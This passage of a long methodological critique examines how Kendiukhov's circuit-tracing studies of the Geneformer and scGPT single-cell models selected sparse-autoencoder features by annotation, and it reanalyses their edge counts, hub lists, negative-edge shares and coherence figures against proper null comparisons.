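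The quantity they want to know is attribution. Let H be the model's internal activity on a prompt, F(H) the resulting output, and Δ(H) the change that an intervention makes to the activity. Then

attribution = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each number in H. Multiplying the gradient by the change the intervention makes, and averaging over prompts, gives a first estimate of the intervention's effect.

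Proposition 1 of the paper concerns interventions that move the activity in a direction in which it never varies on ordinary prompts. For these, the observed activities and outputs are compatible with any attribution, positive or negative. The proof constructs a second output function that matches the first on every observed prompt:

F′(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

Here x₁ is one of the observed activities and ζ is a vector at right angles to all the differences between observed activities. The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so correlations, group averages and all other observational statistics stay the same. But the attribution changes by ūᵀζ, where ū is the average change the intervention makes. Since ζ can have any length and either sign, the attribution can take any value.

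For example, suppose the activity consists of two numbers and is (1, 2) on one prompt and (3, 2) on another, and the outputs are 1 and 3. One function that fits is "output the first number". Another is "output the first number, plus 10 times the amount by which the second exceeds 2". Ablating a feature with direction (0, 1) sets the second number to zero. Under the first function the output doesn't change, and under the second it falls by 20. If the multiplier were −10 instead of 10, the function would still fit both prompts, but the output would rise by 20.

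The construction fails if activity varies in every direction across the whole population of prompts. A set of n prompts can cover at most n − 1 directions. Geneformer's stream has 1,152 numbers per gene, so a large sample of genes could easily cover every direction. But an ablation changes many genes in a cell at once, and later layers combine information across genes, so the relevant activity for a cell with 1,000 genes has 1,152,000 numbers. In that space, 200 cells can cover at most 199 directions.

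The proposition also applies only to inferences from observation. Anyone with access to the model can calculate the gradient or run the ablation.

### What this means for annotations

Annotations use even less information than the statistics that Guo and colleagues consider. Both of Kendiukhov's labelling procedures compare a list of genes with databases, and neither accounts for what later layers do with the feature.

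This allows a simpler argument. Suppose someone replaced only layers 6 to 17 of Geneformer. Every layer-5 feature would keep its label, but any of its edges could change. So a label can't determine a feature's edges by itself. This argument doesn't need an unexplored direction. It also doesn't assume, as the proof of Proposition 1 does, that the output responds smoothly. That assumption fails for target features because TopK switches them on and off abruptly.

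Neither argument rules out a correlation between labels and effects in the trained model. Training adjusts all the layers together, and a process important for predicting gene activity might produce features with clear labels and large effects. Guo and colleagues still consider observational scores useful for finding candidate features, though in their experiments gradients predicted the effects of ablation much better. For Geneformer, finding out whether annotated features differ in their effects requires intervening on some unannotated ones as well.

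### What a selective study can claim

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers who make a claim should specify the exact quantity they want to know, the kind of intervention, the alternative explanations their evidence can't distinguish, and the conditions under which the result should carry over to new cases. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

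For circuit tracing, the quantity might be the mean number of edges per feature in layer 5, and the intervention is setting one feature to zero. The evidence can't show whether an effect passes through the layers in between or just remains in the residual stream. The result applies directly to the traced features, in the cells and with the SAEs the researcher used. Extending it to other features requires a reason to think they behave similarly.

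Choosing features by annotation doesn't make the individual edges wrong. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* distinguishes internal validity, whether a result is correct for the cases studied, from external validity, whether it holds for others. Ablating a DNA repair feature has the same effect however the researcher chose it. One well-measured edge is also enough to show that a certain kind of connection exists in the model.

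Choosing features with known biology can also be the right design. Meng points out that a dataset's quality depends on the study's purpose. If a researcher asks how Geneformer represents DNA repair, the relevant population is the features that represent DNA repair, and the others don't enter the bias formula. Labels also let researchers recognise a sequence such as the one Kendiukhov traced from DNA damage features in layers 0 and 5 to a cell-division feature in layer 17.

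This defence has limits even for known biology. About 2,200 of the 4,065 features traced in the layer-5 study have annotations, and the 30 with the highest scores may not be typical of them. Some features that represent a familiar process may also have narrowly missed the threshold for a label.

It also doesn't cover claims about the whole model. Kendiukhov concludes from the 52.9% figure that "over half of the model's computational pathways connect biologically related features." That claim covers every edge from every feature. Supporting it would require tracing unannotated source features and finding a way to judge whether two features are related when one has no label.

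## The selective experiment: tracing the 30 best-annotated features per layer

Kendiukhov's claim about "over half" of Geneformer's pathways rests on 120 source features, 30 from each of four layers. The annotation quality score picked them out. A feature's score is

score = Σ −log₁₀(p), summed over its significant database matches

A match with p = 10⁻⁶ adds 6 points. In Kendiukhov's atlas, annotated features in layer 0 average about nine matches, and nine matches of that strength would score 54. A feature with 113 such matches would score 678.

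### From an ablation to an edge

For each source feature, Kendiukhov repeated four steps in 200 cells:

1. Run the cell through the unmodified model and store the residual stream after every layer.
2. Ablate the source feature by subtracting its contribution from the stream at the source layer.
3. Run the remaining layers from this modified stream.
4. Encode both versions of each later layer with that layer's SAE, and subtract one from the other to get the change in every target feature.

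Kendiukhov computed two numbers from each target's list of changes. Cohen's d is the mean change divided by the standard deviation. Consistency is the share of cells in which the change has the same sign as the mean. A source and a target have an edge if the absolute value of d is above 0.5 and consistency is above 0.7.

Suppose the changes in five cells are −0.4, −0.2, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.2. The mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so d is −1.07. Four of the five changes are negative, so consistency is 0.8. With these values, the pair has an edge. Now suppose another target changes by −4, +3, −5, +2 and −1. Its mean change is five times as large, but d is only −0.28 and consistency is 0.6, so there is no edge.

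So d measures how regular an effect is, and a tiny change that recurs in every cell can have a very large d. Kendiukhov calls the divisor a pooled standard deviation, but the procedure stores only the variance of the changes, which the example uses. The two thresholds are also nearly redundant, because a d of 0.5 already implies a consistency of 0.69 if the changes follow a normal distribution.

Sampling noise should produce few false edges, because with 200 cells, a target with no real response would have to fall about seven standard errors from zero to reach a d of 0.5.

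### The four conditions

Kendiukhov ran the procedure under four conditions, which vary the model, the cells and the SAEs' training data. The cells are either K562 or a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human tissues. An edge is negative, which Kendiukhov calls inhibitory, if ablating the source lowers the target.

| Model | Cells traced | SAE training cells | Sources | Edges | Negative edges | Coherence |
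|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 | 120 | 52,116 | 80.1% | 52.9% |
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 and tissue | 90 | 13,396 with the next row | about 80% | 68.8% |
| Geneformer | Tissue | K562 and tissue | 90 | See previous row | 89.4% | 68.5% |
| scGPT | Tissue | Tissue | 90 | 31,380 | 65.5% | 53.0% |

Every condition used the 30 best-annotated features per source layer. Because the selection rule never changed, agreement between the rows can't show that a result doesn't depend on it.

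### Two totals for the same experiment

The edge counts in the table don't match the counts Kendiukhov reports for each source layer. For the main Geneformer condition, the per-layer counts add up to 164,872, more than three times the table's total of 52,116. The scGPT counts are 49,777 for layer 0, 41,409 for layer 4 and 11,361 for layer 8. They add up to 102,547, but the reported total is 31,380.

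Kendiukhov describes the combined graph as the union of all significant edges across source layers. A union removes duplicates, but an edge from a layer-0 feature can't duplicate one from a layer-4 feature, so the union's edge count should equal the sum of the layers' counts. The paper doesn't explain why they differ.

The smaller totals can't be complete counts. Kendiukhov lists seven scGPT hubs with 30,777 targets in total. If scGPT had only 31,380 edges, the other 83 sources would have 603 edges between them.

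A cap of 50 stored edges per source feature per later layer would explain the reported totals. scGPT's three source layers have 11, 7 and 3 later layers, which makes 21 pairs of source and later layers. With 30 source features per layer, the maximum would be 30 × 21 × 50 = 31,500 edges, and the reported total is 99.6% of that. Geneformer's source layers 0, 5 and 11 form 35 such pairs, so the same cap would allow 52,500 edges, plus a few more from the fourth source layer. The reported total is just below that, at 52,116. The cap is inferred from this arithmetic, since the methods don't mention one, but the code that saves the edges would show whether it exists.

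If there was a cap, Geneformer's largest hub, a Golgi feature in layer 0 with 8,028 targets, could contribute at most 17 × 50 = 850 edges to the combined graph. The percentages in the table would then give nearly equal weight to hubs and ordinary sources in the same layer, and more weight to sources in earlier layers, which have more later layers to affect. If the procedure kept each source's strongest edges, which would be the natural choice, the percentages would describe those edges and might not hold for the rest.

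Kendiukhov also uses the smaller total in the later layer-5 study, dividing 52,116 by 30 as though all those edges came from the 30 sources in layer 5. This gives 1,737 edges per source. The selective study's own count for layer 5 is 41,684 edges, or 1,389 per source.

### Edge density

The 120 Geneformer sources average 1,374 edges each, using the larger total. The experiment traced no other Geneformer features, so the size of the selection bias is unknown. Selection could plausibly raise the average, because a feature with a tight group of related genes may have many later features that use the same genes, and a feature that is active at more genes changes the stream in more places.

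With the multi-tissue SAEs, a layer-0 source averaged 236 edges to layer 5 in K562 cells but only 75 in tissue cells. Kendiukhov suggests that this is a selection effect, because annotation had favoured features suited to K562 cells, and these mattered less in other cell types. If so, the density of the circuit depends on how well the chosen features fit the cells, and choosing different features could have narrowed or even reversed the gap.

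A few hubs also strongly affect averages over 30 features. Kendiukhov found that scGPT's layer-4 sources had more edges per later layer than its layer-0 sources, and proposed that the middle of the network collects information and then broadcasts it. The per-layer counts give averages of 197 for layer 4 and 151 for layer 0. Without the three layer-4 hubs and four layer-0 hubs that Kendiukhov lists, the averages fall to 137 and 121. Most of the difference comes from these seven hubs, which another set of 30 features might not have included.

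### Negative edges

Most edges are negative in all four conditions, with the share ranging from 65% to 89%. Kendiukhov concludes that features mostly carry information that later features depend on, and describes the dominance of negative edges as "invariant to architecture and cell type". That description fits only loosely, since the share varies by 24 percentage points.

This result has no null comparison, and 50% may not be the right baseline. Removing something from the stream may lower later features more often than it raises them, whatever the model has learned, because some later features read the removed direction and will fall. Ablating random directions of the same size would show how much of the 80% to expect from any removal.

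The positive edges are also hard to interpret. Kendiukhov attributes them to disinhibition, meaning that the ablated feature had been suppressing others. But if the ablation pushes a feature out of the 32 that TopK keeps at each gene, another takes its place, with activity rising from zero. This competition happens inside the SAE, so some of the positive edges may be weak evidence of suppression in Geneformer or scGPT.

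Selecting well-annotated features could raise or lower the share of negative edges. Well-annotated sources might have more targets that represent the same genes, and the activations of those targets should mostly fall when the source is removed. Unannotated sources that mix several processes might have more scattered effects. But I would be surprised if selection alone raised the share from a minority to 80%, because the effect of removing a direction applies to unannotated features too.

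The skew towards negative edges also affects a later test, in which Kendiukhov used the circuits to predict how genes in K562 cells respond when CRISPRi reduces another gene's activity. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, which Kendiukhov compares with a chance level of 50%. But if most predictions and most real responses are negative, they will agree more than half the time even if they are unrelated. For example, if 80% of predictions and 60% of responses were negative, they would agree by chance in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of cases. Kendiukhov doesn't report the share of negative responses, so we can't tell whether 56.4% is better than chance. In a second measure, 36 of 599 source genes had predicted targets that were enriched for real responders at p < 0.05, slightly more than the roughly 30 expected by chance.

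### Biological coherence

Selection could most clearly affect coherence, because the score favors features with many terms, and features with more terms are more likely to share one with another feature. Among the edges Kendiukhov highlights, a layer-0 feature for nervous system development is the source of seven of the ten Geneformer edges with the most shared terms. It shares 142 terms with an endosome feature, so it must have at least 142 terms itself, more than fifteen times the layer-0 average.

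Coherence is almost identical in Geneformer (52.9%) and scGPT (53.0%), which Kendiukhov takes to reflect how biological knowledge is organised. That may well be right, but it weakens the case for treating coherence as evidence about the models. If the structure of the databases makes about half of all richly annotated pairs share a term, then about half of the unconnected pairs should share one too.

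The multi-tissue results fit the same explanation. Moving from K562 to tissue cells made the circuits three to five times sparser, but coherence barely changed (68.8% to 68.5%). Kendiukhov concludes that coherence is a property of the SAE dictionary rather than the cells. The number of terms per feature is one such property, and it stayed the same because the features and their labels didn't change. The rise in coherence from 52.9% to 68.8% is harder to explain because the new SAEs came with new sources, new labels and fewer later layers to measure.

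The missing null comparison would need no more model runs. For each source, a researcher could replace its targets with random annotated features from the same layers and count how many share a term with the source. This would hold the source's number of terms fixed. Matching each random feature to the target it replaces by number of terms would hold the targets' numbers fixed too.

Kendiukhov applied a stricter criterion elsewhere in the study. That analysis assigned a Gene Ontology process, or domain, to the features at each end of an edge and treated two domains as linked if they shared at least three genes. Of the 37,088 edges with a domain at each end, only 19.5% joined linked domains. Kendiukhov presents the other 80.5% as candidate discoveries, so the same circuits that looked mostly familiar under the looser criterion look mostly novel here.

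The stricter figure is probably better evidence of real biological structure. The 1,126 domains can form about 633,000 pairs, and there were 14,021 links, so at most 2.2% of possible pairs are linked. By comparison, 19.5% of edges joined linked domains, about nine times that rate. Broad domains have more links and probably more edges, which would raise the rate expected by chance above 2.2%, but that rate would have to be much higher to account for 19.5%.

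### Which features are hubs

Geneformer's largest hubs in the main condition include layer-0 features for Golgi organisation (8,028 targets), RNA methylation (6,921), cholesterol synthesis (5,096) and RNA splicing (4,782). In scGPT, four of the seven largest hubs represent mitochondrial electron transport, the process by which cells extract most of their energy. Kendiukhov infers that scGPT's representation is organised around energy metabolism, and suggests that the models' different training objectives explain the difference.

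Selecting features by annotation weakens the hub lists more than any other conclusion. The experiment traced 30 of the 4,608 features in each source layer, or 0.65%. If annotation had nothing to do with hub status, the layer's true top hub would have a 0.65% chance of being among them. Unannotated features could not be selected. The lists therefore rank hubs only among the best-annotated features, and a list drawn from all the model's features could be entirely different.

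The themes may also come from the score. KEGG lists many of the same electron-transport genes under oxidative phosphorylation, thermogenesis and several neurodegenerative diseases, so a feature for those genes easily matches several pathways. Four of the seven hubs are energy features, which would be striking if only five of the 90 sources were energy features, but not if half were. Kendiukhov doesn't break down the sources by theme, so readers can't tell whether energy features are overrepresented among the hubs.

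When multi-tissue SAEs were used with the same Geneformer model and K562 cells, the top three hubs were features for histone modification, RNA processing and DNA damage response. RNA processing appears in both lists, but Golgi organisation is no longer at the top.

### The order of processes across layers

Kendiukhov also used the circuits to order biological processes by average layer. Signalling processes such as the MAPK cascade had an average layer below 1, while regulation of gene expression and RNA surveillance had averages above 16. This resembles the order of events in a cell, where signals arrive before gene activity changes.

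The choice of sources could produce much of this pattern. Layer 0 has no earlier layer, so its features can appear in the graph only as sources. The MAPK cascade has an average layer of 0.1, so nearly all of its appearances are at layer 0 and come from features selected by annotation score. Processes with average layers above 16 appear almost entirely as targets. An untraced MAPK feature in layer 9 could enter the graph only if one of the selected sources affected it.

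Kendiukhov gives particular weight to 300 edges from DNA damage features to cell-cycle features, all of which run from an earlier layer to a later one. Every edge in the graph runs in that direction, because the method measures only later layers. A more informative test would compare these 300 with the number of edges from cell-cycle features to DNA damage features, adjusting for how many sources of each kind Kendiukhov traced.

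### Domain pairs shared by both models

Kendiukhov did test the overlap between Geneformer and scGPT against a null, after reducing each edge to a pair of domains, such as Golgi organisation to protein insertion into membranes. Geneformer had 13,698 distinct pairs, scGPT had 3,511, and 1,142 appeared in both. That overlap was 10.6 times the average of 107.3 from 1,000 random permutations of the labels (p < 0.001).

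Permuting labels accounts for coincidental matches between two random graphs, but whether it accounts for selection depends on which labels are permuted. Both graphs start from features with high annotation scores, and the same finely subdivided areas of biology could supply source features in both models. Shuffling the source labels would remove that similarity, so the estimate of chance agreement would not include it.

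As a rough estimate, the two models would share about 38 pairs if all pairs of the 1,126 domains were equally likely (13,698 × 3,511 / 1,126²). The overlap would be larger if every scGPT source domain were also a Geneformer source domain, even with random targets. Geneformer's 13,698 pairs start from at most 210 distinct sources, so each source has about 65 targets on average, or 5.8% of all domains. About 200 of scGPT's 3,511 pairs (5.8%) would then appear in both models without any similarity in how the models connect domains.

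Kendiukhov's null of 107.3 is well above 38, so the permutation must preserve some of the unevenness between domains. An overlap of 1,142 is large even against a null of 200. Shared wiring, or at least a shared tendency to connect features with related genes, is therefore the most likely explanation for a good part of the overlap, though the factor of 10.6 is probably too high. Keeping the source labels fixed and permuting only the target labels would give a fairer figure, but that figure would still apply only to circuits that start from well-annotated features.

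### Disease processes

Kendiukhov reports that disease-related domains are more central in the circuits (p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹) and 3.59 times more likely to appear in the pairs shared by both models. Kendiukhov identified these domains by matching keywords for ten broad categories, including cell cycle, metabolism and transcription regulation, and adding a set of transcription factors. This method classifies 1,073 of the 1,126 domains as disease-related. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the categories are broad and puts more weight on the comparison with other domains, but there are only 53 of those.

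Comparing those groups doesn't remove the selection effect. Researchers study disease genes heavily, so these genes have more database terms, and features that respond to them should get higher scores. A domain can have outgoing edges only if it contains a selected source, and one source can add hundreds. Disease domains could therefore become central because their features scored high enough to be traced. Counting only incoming edges would partly fix this, since the experiment measured all targets the same way, but those edges would still come from the selected sources.

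### The comparison with co-activation

The March study includes one check that uses sources chosen differently, a comparison with the co-activation map. The map and the causal circuits share no sources, yet across three pairs of Geneformer layers, 91% to 95% of the circuits' targets were also targets in the map. Kendiukhov concludes that the overlap "validates both methods".

The overlap means little without knowing how many features the map reaches. If 90% of a layer's features are targets in the map, then about 90% of any random set of features will be too. The atlas gives the number of live features in each layer, meaning those that were active at least once in a held-out sample, and the chance rates follow from that:

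| Layers | Live features in the later layer | Share that are co-activation targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,576 | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,598 | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,580 | 91.8% |

So chance alone would give an overlap of about 90% to 95%, and Kendiukhov found 91% to 95%. The check provides essentially no evidence that the two methods agree, or that the results would hold for different sources.

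A higher overlap would not have helped much to show whether selection matters, either. The two maps share no sources and therefore no edges, and two sources can reach the same targets with effects of different sizes and opposite signs. To test this, a researcher would have to ablate the co-activation sources as well and compare their edge counts, signs and effect sizes with those of the annotated sources.

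Comparing the two methods on the same sources would be easier. In the atlas, Kendiukhov found that 98.4% of layer-0 features have at least one strong co-activation partner in layer 5, so most of the 30 annotated sources in layer 0 probably do too. Their partners could be compared with their causal targets. The comparison would also be more informative in scGPT, because co-activation targets make up only 62.9% of its last layer when the sources are in layer 8, so an overlap of 95% would be well above chance.

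## The exhaustive experiment: tracing 4,065 features of one layer

None of the selective study's checks involved ablating an unannotated feature. Kendiukhov did this later in March 2026 by tracing almost every feature in layer 5 of Geneformer, annotated or not. The model, cell type and edge thresholds were the same as in the selective study, so the results can be compared with those for its 30 layer-5 sources.

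The data only partly support Kendiukhov's conclusion that sampling by annotation "systematically misrepresents the territory". An annotation filter would have excluded eight of the 20 most connected features. But unannotated features are no more common among those 20 than in the layer as a whole, and the best-annotated sources have about as many edges as the average source.

### Design and computing time

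Kendiukhov traced the 4,065 layer-5 features that were active at 0.1% or more of gene positions. Kendiukhov found 4,576 live features in this layer when building the atlas, so the "exhaustive" experiment covered 89% of them and left out 511. A K562 cell has about 2,028 genes in its input, so a feature right at the threshold is active at about two genes per cell.

About 2,190 of the traced features have an annotation and 1,880 do not. Among all live features in the layer, the atlas lists 2,383 annotated and 2,193 unannotated. If the two labelling procedures agreed on every feature, about 62% of the 511 untraced features would be unannotated. This is only a rough guide because the procedures use different gene lists and databases, but even the exhaustive experiment may have left out slightly more unannotated features than annotated ones.

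Kendiukhov ablated each source in 20 cells and measured the responses in layers 6, 11 and 17. The first step was to run the unmodified model once on each cell and store the stream at layer 5, the activities of the layer-5 features, and the activities of all features in the three target layers. Each ablation could then start from the stored stream and run only the 12 layers after layer 5.

Kendiukhov attributes the whole reduction in computing time, from about 20 days to 17.7 hours, to the stored results, but they can't explain all of this 27-fold difference. Without them, each ablation would need a full run through 18 layers as well as the 12 layers after the ablation, which is 30 layers of computation instead of 12, or 2.5 times as much.

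The selective study had already mostly avoided repeating the unmodified runs. Kendiukhov lists 6,200 passes for its layer-5 sources, which equals 200 unmodified runs plus 30 × 200 ablated runs. They took 140 minutes. At that speed, the 81,300 ablated runs of the exhaustive experiment would have taken about 31 hours, so the 20-day estimate must assume slower code or more cells. Using 20 cells instead of 200 saved more time than avoiding the repeated runs. At the speed of the exhaustive experiment, 200 cells would take about a week, which is feasible on one laptop.

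### Edges and hubs

The experiment found 1,393,850 edges. The number falls with distance from layer 5:

| Target layer | Edges | Edges per source | Share of possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 695,000 | 171 | 3.7% |
| 11 | about 443,000 | 109 | 2.4% |
| 17 | about 256,000 | 63 | 1.4% |
| All three | 1,393,850 | 343 | 2.5% |

The mean is 343 edges per source feature and the median is 284, so a minority of well-connected features raise the mean. Kendiukhov counts 72 hubs, or 1.8% of the source features, each with more than 1,000 edges.

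These hubs look like the upper end of a continuous range rather than a separate class. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the edge count follows a bell curve, would put about 82 of the 4,065 features above 1,000 edges if it had the same mean and median as the data. This is slightly more than the 72 observed. The distribution has no visible break, so the number of hubs depends on the cutoff chosen.

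The hubs also may not hold a large share of the edges. If each had only 1,000, the minimum for a hub, together they would hold 5% of the total. To hold half, they would need an average of about 9,700 edges each, enough to connect to 70% of the 13,824 features in the three target layers. That is unlikely, since the most connected layer-5 source in the selective study had 4,703 edges across 12 layers.

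### Do unannotated features dominate the hubs?

Kendiukhov writes that the layer-5 circuit is "dominated by unannotated hub features" and takes the top 20 as evidence of systematic annotation bias. In a later forum post about the three Geneformer studies, Kendiukhov goes further, writing that the features that matter most are "disproportionately the ones that lack biological labels".

Both statements rest on the finding that 40% of the top 20 hubs have no annotation. Whether 40% is a lot depends on how many features lack annotations in the first place:

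| Group | Annotated | Unannotated | Share unannotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traced features | about 2,190 | about 1,880 | 46.2% |
| Top 20 by number of edges | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Average for 20 features drawn at random | 10.8 | 9.2 | 46.2% |

Of the 20 hubs, 12 have annotations and eight do not. A random draw of 20 features would include eight or fewer unannotated ones about 37% of the time, so there is no evidence that unannotated features are over- or under-represented among the hubs. "Disproportionately" and "dominated" are therefore both wrong for this list.

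But twenty features are too few to rule out a difference. Treating the 20 as a sample of highly connected features gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64% for the unannotated share. At the lower end, an unannotated feature would be about a quarter as likely as an annotated one to rank this high, and at the upper end about twice as likely. At least 14 of the 20 would have had to be unannotated to give reasonable evidence that unannotated features are overrepresented. Testing all 72 hubs would be more informative. About 33 should be unannotated by chance, and a count below 25 or above 41 would suggest a real difference.

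The choice of labelling procedure hardly affects the expected number. With the atlas's labels, 47.9% of live layer-5 features are unannotated, which gives an expected 9.6 out of 20. But the eight hubs are known to be unannotated only under the layer-5 study's procedure, and the atlas might label some of them.

The features with the most edges also don't necessarily matter most to the model. An edge requires a consistent response, but that response can be very small, so a hub could shift thousands of later features by tiny amounts and barely change the model's predictions. Measuring importance would require recording the model's output. The exhaustive experiment didn't do this, so it can't show whether unannotated features matter more or less than annotated ones. For the atlas, Kendiukhov did measure how ablation changed Geneformer's output, but only for 50 richly annotated features in layer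 11.

An annotation filter still excludes these eight hubs, whether or not unannotated features are overrepresented. If 40% of all 72 hubs were unannotated, the filter would exclude about 29.

It is less clear what a researcher would learn from the missing hubs, because connectivity alone doesn't show what they represent. Kendiukhov suggests that some may represent biology missing from the databases and others may be abstractions the model uses to summarise the state of a cell. In a later list of open problems, Kendiukhov adds that they may encode technical properties of the data.

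### The 27-fold comparison

Kendiukhov describes the new circuit as a 27-fold expansion over selective sampling, comparing its 1,393,850 edges with the selective study's 52,116. The selective study's total, which was apparently capped, covers 120 sources in four layers and includes edges to many layers that the exhaustive experiment didn't measure.

A fair comparison uses the same source layer and the same target layers. Kendiukhov reports that the 30 best-annotated layer-5 sources had 191 edges each at layer 6, falling to 62 at layer 17. They averaged 1,389 each over all 12 later layers, which leaves an average of 114 for each of the ten layers in between.

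| Target layer | 30 best-annotated sources, 200 cells | 4,065 sources, 20 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 191 | 171 |
| 7 to 16 | 114 on average | 109 at layer 11 |
| 17 | 62 | 63 |

The selective study found about 7,600 edges from layer 5 to layers 6 and 17, and the exhaustive experiment found about 951,000. This increase of about 125-fold is much larger than Kendiukhov's figure, but nearly all of it comes from tracing 135 times as many source features. The ratio of total edges would be large even if annotated and unannotated features behaved identically.

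The number of edges per source is more useful. The best-annotated sources have 12% more edges than the average source at layer 6 and 2% fewer at layer 17. If they have about 114 edges each at layer 11, they have 367 each over the three layers, compared with an average of 343 for all sources.

Kendiukhov instead compares 343 with 1,737 edges per source, a gap of 1,394. Using the wrong total accounts for 348 of these. Restricting the selective study to three target layers removes about another 1,022 from the gap. That leaves only about 24 edges to be explained by annotation, the number of cells and chance.

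A difference of 24 edges is well within what chance could produce with 30 features. Under the log-normal distribution described above, edge counts have a standard deviation of about 232, so the mean of 30 randomly chosen features would typically differ from the true mean by about 42. The selective study's average also depends on which features were chosen. Without the most connected layer-5 source, the average over 12 layers would fall 8%, from 1,389 to 1,275.

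So choosing the best-annotated features probably didn't distort average connectivity in layer 5 much. It could have introduced a bias of 10% or 20% in either direction, but not the fivefold difference that Kendiukhov's comparison implies. The decline with distance appears in both studies, so it isn't limited to well-annotated sources.

This evidence covers only the top of the annotation ranking, so it doesn't show how the remaining 2,160 or so annotated features compare with the unannotated ones.

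The exhaustive experiment also covers only one layer, layer 5. In the selective study, the 30 layer-15 sources had 279 edges each at layer 16 and 336 at layer 17, so their effects grew with distance instead of fading. Layer 5 is also unusual because the atlas divides its features into 12 co-activation modules, more than in any other layer. A close match between well-annotated features and the rest in layer 5 suggests the same may hold in other layers but doesn't establish it.

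### Missing hubs because the sample is small

The selective study traced only 30 of the layer's features, and a sample of that size will miss most hubs no matter how the researcher chooses it. Kendiukhov, however, attributes the missed hubs to the study's reliance on annotations.

Suppose a researcher had drawn 30 of the 4,065 features at random. The chance that none of them is one of the 72 hubs is

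C(3993, 30) / C(4065, 30) ≈ 0.58

A random sample of 30 features would contain 0.53 hubs on average, and a sample would need about 165 features to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A random sample of 30 would have about a 6% chance of including any of the eight unannotated hubs in the top 20. Filtering by annotation reduced that chance to zero, but the small sample size was the main reason for missing these hubs.

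The annotated sources may have included a hub. The most connected of the 30 had 4,703 edges across 12 layers. If these were distributed across layers like the average source's edges, about 1,240 would fall in layers 6, 11 and 17, enough for the source to count as a hub in the exhaustive experiment. One hub in 30 would be slightly more than a random sample of that size usually contains.

A researcher who wants a reasonably complete list of hubs needs either a large sample of features not filtered by annotation or a low-compute way to predict which features are likely to be hubs.

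### The effect of using 20 cells

The like-for-like comparison is still between results from 200 cells and results from 20. Kendiukhov lists this as a limitation because fewer cells give less power to detect small effects, and suggests that it may explain the lower number of edges per source.

That doesn't follow here, because the thresholds for an edge (0.5 for d and 0.7 for consistency) are the same however many cells there are. It would follow if an edge had to be statistically significant, since a significance test requires a larger effect when there are fewer observations. With fewer cells, the estimate of d is noisier. For a true d of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.24 with 20 cells and 0.075 with 200. As a result, some real edges will fall below the threshold, but some pairs with a weak effect or none will rise above it.

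The table gives the approximate chance that a pair passes both thresholds, assuming the target's changes follow a normal distribution across cells. The true d is the value that an unlimited number of cells would give.

| True d | Chance of an edge with 20 cells | Chance of an edge with 200 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 13% | Below 1% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 91% | Almost 100% |

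Part of the loss at 0.7 comes from rounding. If 14 of 20 cells agree, consistency is exactly 0.7, which doesn't exceed the threshold. An edge therefore needs 15 agreeing cells, or 75%.

The experiment misses a substantial share of moderate effects, as Kendiukhov suggests. But far more pairs lie below the threshold than above it, so even a low rate of false edges can offset the missed edges in the total count. In the selective study, 191 of the 4,608 features in layer 6 responded to an average source. If using 20 cells missed a quarter of these, or 48 edges, a false-edge rate of 1.1% among the other 4,417 features would replace them all. Low power is therefore a weak explanation for a lower count, and using 20 cells may well have raised the count.

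The real rate of false edges is hard to estimate. It can't be 2% at layer 17, because that would give about 90 false edges per source, and the experiment found only 63 edges per source, true and false combined. Many targets probably don't change when a given source is removed, and others change in only a few cells, which keeps d low. But even at a rate of 0.5%, 23 of the 63 edges would be false. Kendiukhov calls 1,393,850 a lower bound on the complexity of the model's circuits. It is a lower bound in that most layers remain untraced, but some of the edges counted would probably disappear with more cells.

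This somewhat weakens the like-for-like comparison. If false edges outnumber lost ones, the average source has fewer than 343 real edges, and the gap between the best-annotated sources and the rest is larger than the table suggests. If lost edges outnumber false ones, the gap is smaller or even reversed. At layer 17, the figures 62 and 63 could be nearly equal because the two kinds of error cancel out.

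Rarely active sources may also produce false edges. A feature at the activity threshold might be inactive in several of the 20 cells, and ablating it there changes nothing. In the selective study, the layer-0 sources took 24 fewer passes than 30 features in 200 cells would require, which suggests that the code skips such cells. If the exhaustive code does the same without requiring a minimum number of cells, some values of d are computed from very few observations. With ten cells, a target with no real response would pass both thresholds about 8% of the time under the same normal assumption. Across 13,824 targets, that would produce more than 1,100 false edges, enough to make the source a hub.

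The true rate is probably lower for the reasons given above, and Kendiukhov may have guarded against this. Still, anyone who wants to study the unannotated hubs should first check how many cells each was active in. Retracing the top 20 hubs in 200 cells would take about an hour at the speed of the exhaustive experiment.

### Comparisons that Kendiukhov did not report

The exhaustive data could provide much better evidence on the question about selection than the top 20 hubs do. The most direct test would compare the mean number of edges for annotated and unannotated sources, but Kendiukhov doesn't report these two means. With roughly 2,000 features in each group and a standard deviation of 232, the difference between the means would have a standard error of about 7 edges, so a gap of 15 edges, or 4% of the mean, would be detectable.

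Kendiukhov also does not report how connectivity changes with the annotation quality score. A plot of edge count against score would show whether the top 1% are typical. It would also let a researcher examine weakly annotated features separately. The exhaustive study puts them in the same "annotated" group as features with a hundred terms.

Comparing the edge counts of the selective study's 30 layer-5 sources with those of the other 4,035 features in the exhaustive data would show how well the selective sample represented its layer, without the difference in cell numbers. The 30 sources were active in enough cells for all 6,000 ablated runs, so they almost certainly passed the activity threshold and are among the 4,065. All edge counts in the exhaustive data come from the same 20 cells.

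All of these comparisons should account for how often each feature is active. A feature active at 50 genes in a cell may have more edges than one active at two genes simply because it is active more often. If annotated features tend to be active more or less often than unannotated ones, the difference in raw means would combine the effects of annotation and frequency. That raw difference would still be the right measure of selection bias, because filtering by annotation also changes the mix of frequencies. The difference adjusted for frequency would help explain where the bias comes from.

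Kendiukhov also leaves out two of the selective study's main results. The first is the share of negative edges, which was 80% for well-annotated Geneformer sources. Each edge in the exhaustive data has a sign, so it would be simple to calculate this share separately for annotated and unannotated sources. Doing so would test whether most features carry information that later features depend on, even in the large part of the layer that the selective study never sampled.

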